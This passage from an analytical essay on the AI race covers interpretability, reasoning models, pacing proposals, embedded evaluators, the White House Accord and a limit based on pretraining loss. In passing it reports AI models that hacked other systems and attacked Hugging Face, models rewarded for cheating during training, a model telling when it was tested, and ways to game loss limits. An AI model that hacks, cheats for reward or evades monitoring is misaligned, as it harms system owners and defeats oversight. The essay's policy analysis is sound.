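Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, before the break-ins of 2026. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work it could test on current ones. He cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda told the podcast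 host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers were too great.

His team still supports some curiosity-driven research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that exploratory projects can be very effective but can also lead researchers into unproductive tangents. It recommends setting a time limit on exploration, then checking the result on a measurable task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning.

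Two leading teams made the same move within about a year, the kind of similarity Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts. But the teams had seen the same disappointing results, and changing course after years of limited progress is sensible in any field. The race probably explains the 18-month deadline better than it explains the loss of faith in the original goal.

Both teams may have moved too early. Nick Cammarata, who helped start this kind of research at OpenAI and now works at the start-up Goodfire, published an optimistic essay in October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long believed that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, which makes individual neurons nearly useless for understanding it. Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's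 neurons. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons' responses have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

The two figures are based on different standards, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from understanding what billions of them do together. But if he is right, the largest companies reduced their work on the ambitious goal just as it was becoming more achievable.

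The work continued elsewhere and, to some extent, at Anthropic. There, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons as safety tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than a purpose-built classifier but better than keyword search, and they needed no extra training. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. Anthropic therefore still supports research on the old question, though Shone and Dunlap justified this work by its immediate uses.

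### Where reasoning models came from

The best counter-example to Hao's claim is OpenAI's work on reasoning models. Pachocki traces these models to a research project called RLSlow, which in mid-2023 produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of such models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier and was under intense commercial pressure, yet it kept the project going and released its first reasoning model in September 2024. A company that cared only about the quickest improvement might have put all its resources into a larger GPT-4.

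Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on reasoning models, illustrates why such projects matter with a story from before he joined OpenAI, when he built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), he recalls that an annual contest between poker programs "turned into a competition of scaling models". In 2015, his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets).

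The team then found a better way for its program to work out its moves during a hand, instead of relying mostly on a strategy computed in advance. Its next program, Libratus, beat four professionals in 2017 by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The contest had encouraged everyone to improve the strategy computed in advance, but the missing idea was to use computing power differently, during the hand itself.

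Reasoning models are a limited counter-example because, although the idea was new, it used more compute and so suited OpenAI's policy of concentrating on a few scalable directions. Brown calls them "a new dimension for scaling". RLSlow shows that a racing company can support uncertain research when success would help it win. It is weaker evidence that such a company would support ideas that would make large data centres unnecessary, or that might take ten years to work.

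Urgency still affects what OpenAI studies. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but prioritises automating AI research and alignment because he considers them more urgent. He also says that current training methods tend to improve easily measured skills faster than others. A company that judges projects by quick gains on benchmarks will probably favour easily measured skills too.

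### Has variety moved or disappeared?

Investors have given large sums to scientists who doubt the main approach. In 2026, AMI Labs raised about $1 billion and Ineffable Intelligence about $1.1 billion, before either had a product. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised even more to look for new ideas. Few academic researchers could have hoped for such budgets before the boom. Competition to find the next breakthrough is part of the reason investors provided them, so the race has paid for some of the variety in AI research.

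But these budgets are small compared with those of the leaders. A billion dollars is 0.2% of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. Investors in a start-up that has raised a billion dollars will also eventually want a product, so the company may not stay exploratory for long.

AI also makes some ideas cheaper to try. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose which neurons to test, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on networks at a scale human researchers couldn't manage. The saving depends on how much of an experiment's cost is labour. Suppose testing an idea takes $20,000 of a researcher's time and $5,000 of computing, and AI cuts the labour cost by 90%. The total falls from $25,000 to $7,000, so the same budget covers more than three times as many ideas. If the computing costs $500,000 instead, the total falls by only about 3%.

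Cheap AI labour should therefore widen small-scale research much more than it widens research on frontier models. This helps because about half of the important innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight modern chips. But cheap AI labour could also narrow research if everyone asks the same few models for ideas. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of this by 2025, because the range of topics in most disciplines changed no faster after language models appeared than before.

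Universities and start-ups may be unable to take up other ideas that OpenAI or Anthropic drops. A method that helps only in very large models needs a company with enough chips to test it, and outsiders can't study the internal activity of a closed model such as Mythos. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which argues that reliance on one type of language model is slowing progress, identifies shared tools and benchmarks as another obstacle, because they make the dominant approach easier to work on. A researcher with a different design has to build more from scratch, and the design may look worse on tests meant for its rivals.

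Much of the variety in research seems to have moved out of the largest companies, and some of the research that only they could do has probably been lost. Nobody has measured how much has moved or been lost. Measuring this would mean following abandoned projects to see whether another organisation took them up, how long that took and whether the new team had enough chips.

Even research that moves to a start-up or large company may benefit the field less than it used to. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI was building on it within a year. A company that made such an important discovery today would have strong reasons to keep the details secret, and other researchers might spend years trying to rediscover it.

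## Can a company slow down without losing its place?

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, which continues at full speed. The company can stop improving its models or improve them more slowly until the rival catches up.

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Leader's progress, in months at full speed | Months gained |
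|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 18 | 6 |

At any of these speeds, the company gains six months, the same as its initial lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in August 2026, so neither could gain much time before the other overtook it. A company that falls behind may lose customers, the revenue that pays for its chips, and researchers who want to work on the best models. It also loses influence over the industry, which is one reason both companies give for wanting to be at the front.

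The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Followers learn from leaders, so a leader that slows down also slows some of the companies behind it. Companies that lost the lead have also often won it back, and Anthropic took the top score in June even after delaying Mythos by four months.

A leading company can probably keep its place after a delay of a few months. But if Anthropic used Mythos for its own research while delaying its release, the delay reduced its sales without slowing its next model much. No company's lead is long enough to give it the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, unless its rivals slow down too.

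### How company leaders came to ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, Jakub Pachocki signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026), he wants company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but said this wouldn't be enough.

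Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. By pacing, he means that companies should keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. The speed at which AI was improving and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that this was necessary. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

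*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours. Their agreement is weak evidence that they will slow down. An executive has a reason to agree in public whether he would hold back if others did or hopes that others will hold back while his own company carries on. Somebody has to look inside the companies to find out which is true.

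### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. This matters for any agreement to slow down because rivals can see only what a company releases. If they can't tell whether it is secretly training something much better, they have less reason to hold back. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step in September without waiting for other companies, and Amodei says embedded evaluators have since begun work there.

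Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that the money to match those salaries would come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and that evaluators who earned a fifth as much would apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts the firm approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

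METR's conduct so far is better than this comparison suggests. It took no payment from Anthropic for its study and reported an inconvenient finding, that the company's progress was speeding up two months after Amodei had called for slower progress. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see, and METR had no power to make the company slow down. Karpf's worry about authority therefore seems better founded than his worry about honesty, at least until evaluators have worked inside these companies for several years.

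### What the White House Accord binds anyone to

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
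2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies committed to them regardless.

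None of the four layers limits the speed of progress, so a company could set up all of them and still improve its models twice as fast. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a formal version of self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

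The fourth layer could still be useful. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. Executives can't ignore such warnings as easily if the people who raise them also report to a board committee. That depends on directors willing to overrule the executives, which went badly at OpenAI in 2023.

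The public seems to want more than this. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and about 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei outlines five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. It would regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally, too. He still opposes stopping development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic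 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A law would deal with some of Karpf's objections, because a company couldn't dismiss its evaluators when they became inconvenient. Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and says obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate", so copying them into law wouldn't be enough.

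Karpf's deeper complaint is that Amodei favours rules that help Anthropic. Trent similarly says that the proposal to slow the frontier works like a moat. Whether they are right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Anthropic is 8 points ahead of a rival on a capability index. If the law lets every company improve by at most 7 points a year, the rival can't close the gap, and Anthropic benefits. If the law instead forbids anyone to pass a certain level without strong safeguards, Anthropic reaches that level first and has to wait while the rival catches up. Audits and evaluators also take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's.

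### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a limit of the second kind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web (November 2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested Pachocki's idea of measuring AI's ability by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss.

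Suppose the companies choose a common set of unseen text and set a limit at a loss of 0.70. If a company used a scaling law to predict that a planned training run would reach 0.69, it would have to present its safeguards before starting or stop the run early. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on its own code, so a limit in this region would apply before they appeared.

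Loss has an advantage over training compute as a measure for setting limits. A fixed limit on compute weakens every year as training methods improve, but a limit on loss doesn't, because models that predict text equally well have the same loss no matter how much compute was used to train them.

In the December post where he published Anthropic's own loss curve, Jared Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

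The first is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. The test would also be easy to game. If it consisted of computer code, for instance, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The official loss would be high enough to look safe, but the finished model would program as well as ever.

The third objection is the most worrying for safety. A company that reaches the limit still has its chips and still faces rivals, so it would probably put more compute into the later stages of training. OpenAI's models were sometimes rewarded for cheating during those stages, before they attacked Hugging Face.

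OpenAI's case for a limit on loss has some merit, though. Models with lower loss depend less on written reasoning, so the limit would help preserve one of the main ways of catching a misbehaving model, even if reinforcement learning continued. A sensible agreement would probably combine it with a limit on later training or on the finished model's abilities. Kaplan did offer to work with OpenAI, so the two companies may be closer to agreeing on what to measure than his objections suggest. They would still have to agree on where to set the limit, and on who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough for it to go beyond that limit.

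### What has slowed so far

OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to slow a company by restricting one model. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI moved its work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips it assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

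These figures imply that out of every 100 chips in the analysis, about 25 were working on Astra-class models before the restriction and about 10 afterwards. The number working on other models rose from about 75 to about 87, so the total fell only from 100 to about 98. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, but it barely reduced how much computing OpenAI did.

The Next Web also reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, they had done less work than the humans.

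Some safety measures permanently increase the compute a company needs. OpenAI uses 20% more compute for monitoring, according to The Next Web. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fixed overhead of 20% sets it back about two months. That delay doesn't grow, so a company can bear it more easily than a lower rate of progress.

OpenAI produced these figures itself. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which found progress speeding up both at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pretraining. But METR's two studies mostly cover work that the companies began before their leaders called for slower progress, so the studies can't show whether the companies will follow through. Nobody has yet confirmed that any frontier company has slowed its overall progress, though embedded evaluators could eventually determine whether Anthropic has.

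The companies' finances don't suggest much restraint either. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying the sale may relieve some pressure from shareholders, but raising that much money adds pressure to earn a return.

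### Would an agreement break competition law?

In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and agreeing to delay better products looks a lot like that. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

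Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Such an exemption deserves suspicion. If three companies agree to postpone their next models by six months, they can also keep charging high prices for the old ones. Customers could not tell how much of the delay was for safety.

The companies can do useful things without a broad exemption. Each can make its own public commitment, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. They can also agree on how to test a model, which is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release it. A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, so companies may wait a long time for such a law.

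### Rivals abroad

By most estimates, the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, American companies that slowed down together could gain about that much time before losing their lead. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

He would make up the difference in two ways. The United States would negotiate with China about AI safety. It would also continue to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which should slow Chinese companies and lengthen the American lead. Mowshowitz says that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. Amodei also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents between the two countries.

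These two policies conflict. China has less reason to trust an agreement to slow down if the other side is trying to keep it behind, and it might see the proposal as another attempt to hold it back. Amodei could reply that a country with fewer chips has more to gain from a deal. China's leaders also have reasons to worry about AI systems that nobody can control, and there was little evidence in 2025 that their government was racing to build superintelligence.

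The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It calls for a United Nations process on verifying what countries do with frontier AI. A body with support beyond any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It would have more legitimacy than a group of American companies, but would probably take years to set up. Amodei's evaluators are already at work, which favours his less ambitious first step.

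### The cost of waiting

Slowing down has a downside even if every country agrees to it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown means many people will die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped write the 2013 model of AI races, has studied this trade-off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when building superintelligence would be best for people who are alive now. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now dies of something. If people have about 40 years left on average, and would live for about 1,400 years with the medicine that a superintelligent AI could provide, building it raises their life expectancy as long as

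(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any chance below about 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, but the companies are discussing whether to build it a year or two later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths the day it arrived, a one-year delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts that chance above 10% within ten years, according to Trent. If it is 10%, a year of safety research would have to lower it to below about 9.3%. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the reduction needed would be much smaller.

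So a short delay looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks the risk is near 10% and that safety researchers would use the time well, but not to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, because a risk that small can't fall by 0.7 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out future generations. When Bostrom included them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction mattered far more than speed.

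Bostrom suggests in his newer paper that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This resembles Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The economic cost of slowing down may be smaller than it seems, because people could keep using existing models, and many organisations take longer to adopt a new model than the delay would last. Drug discovery could suffer more, since researchers can use a better model almost immediately.

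### Would pacing help efficiency or exploratory research?

Amodei's five principles, Pachocki's mandatory standards and the four layers of the Accord are all about safety. None of them would reserve money or chips for efficient methods or exploratory research, both of which Hao says the race has also pushed aside.

Some limits might improve efficiency as a side effect. If no company could go below a certain pretraining loss, those at the limit would have to compete in other ways, such as by offering an equally good model at a lower price. Efficient methods would then attract customers without making the most capable models more dangerous. A limit on compute would also reward efficiency, but more efficient methods would let companies get around the limit.

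The effect on exploratory research is harder to guess. A company that can't release a better model for a year has less reason to put all its researchers on the next one, and some of them might return to ideas that take longer to develop. But a speed limit on recursive self-improvement could also restrict AI agents that test unusual ideas cheaply. And if pacing reduced revenue, projects with no expected product would be easy to cut.

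Companies could also choose which kinds of progress to speed up. OpenAI prioritizes automating AI research over mathematics, but Mowshowitz would like AI to improve faster at mathematics or medicine and more slowly at building its successors. Such a choice would be closer to the kind of progress Hao wants than a rule that slowed everything equally, but no company has offered to make it.
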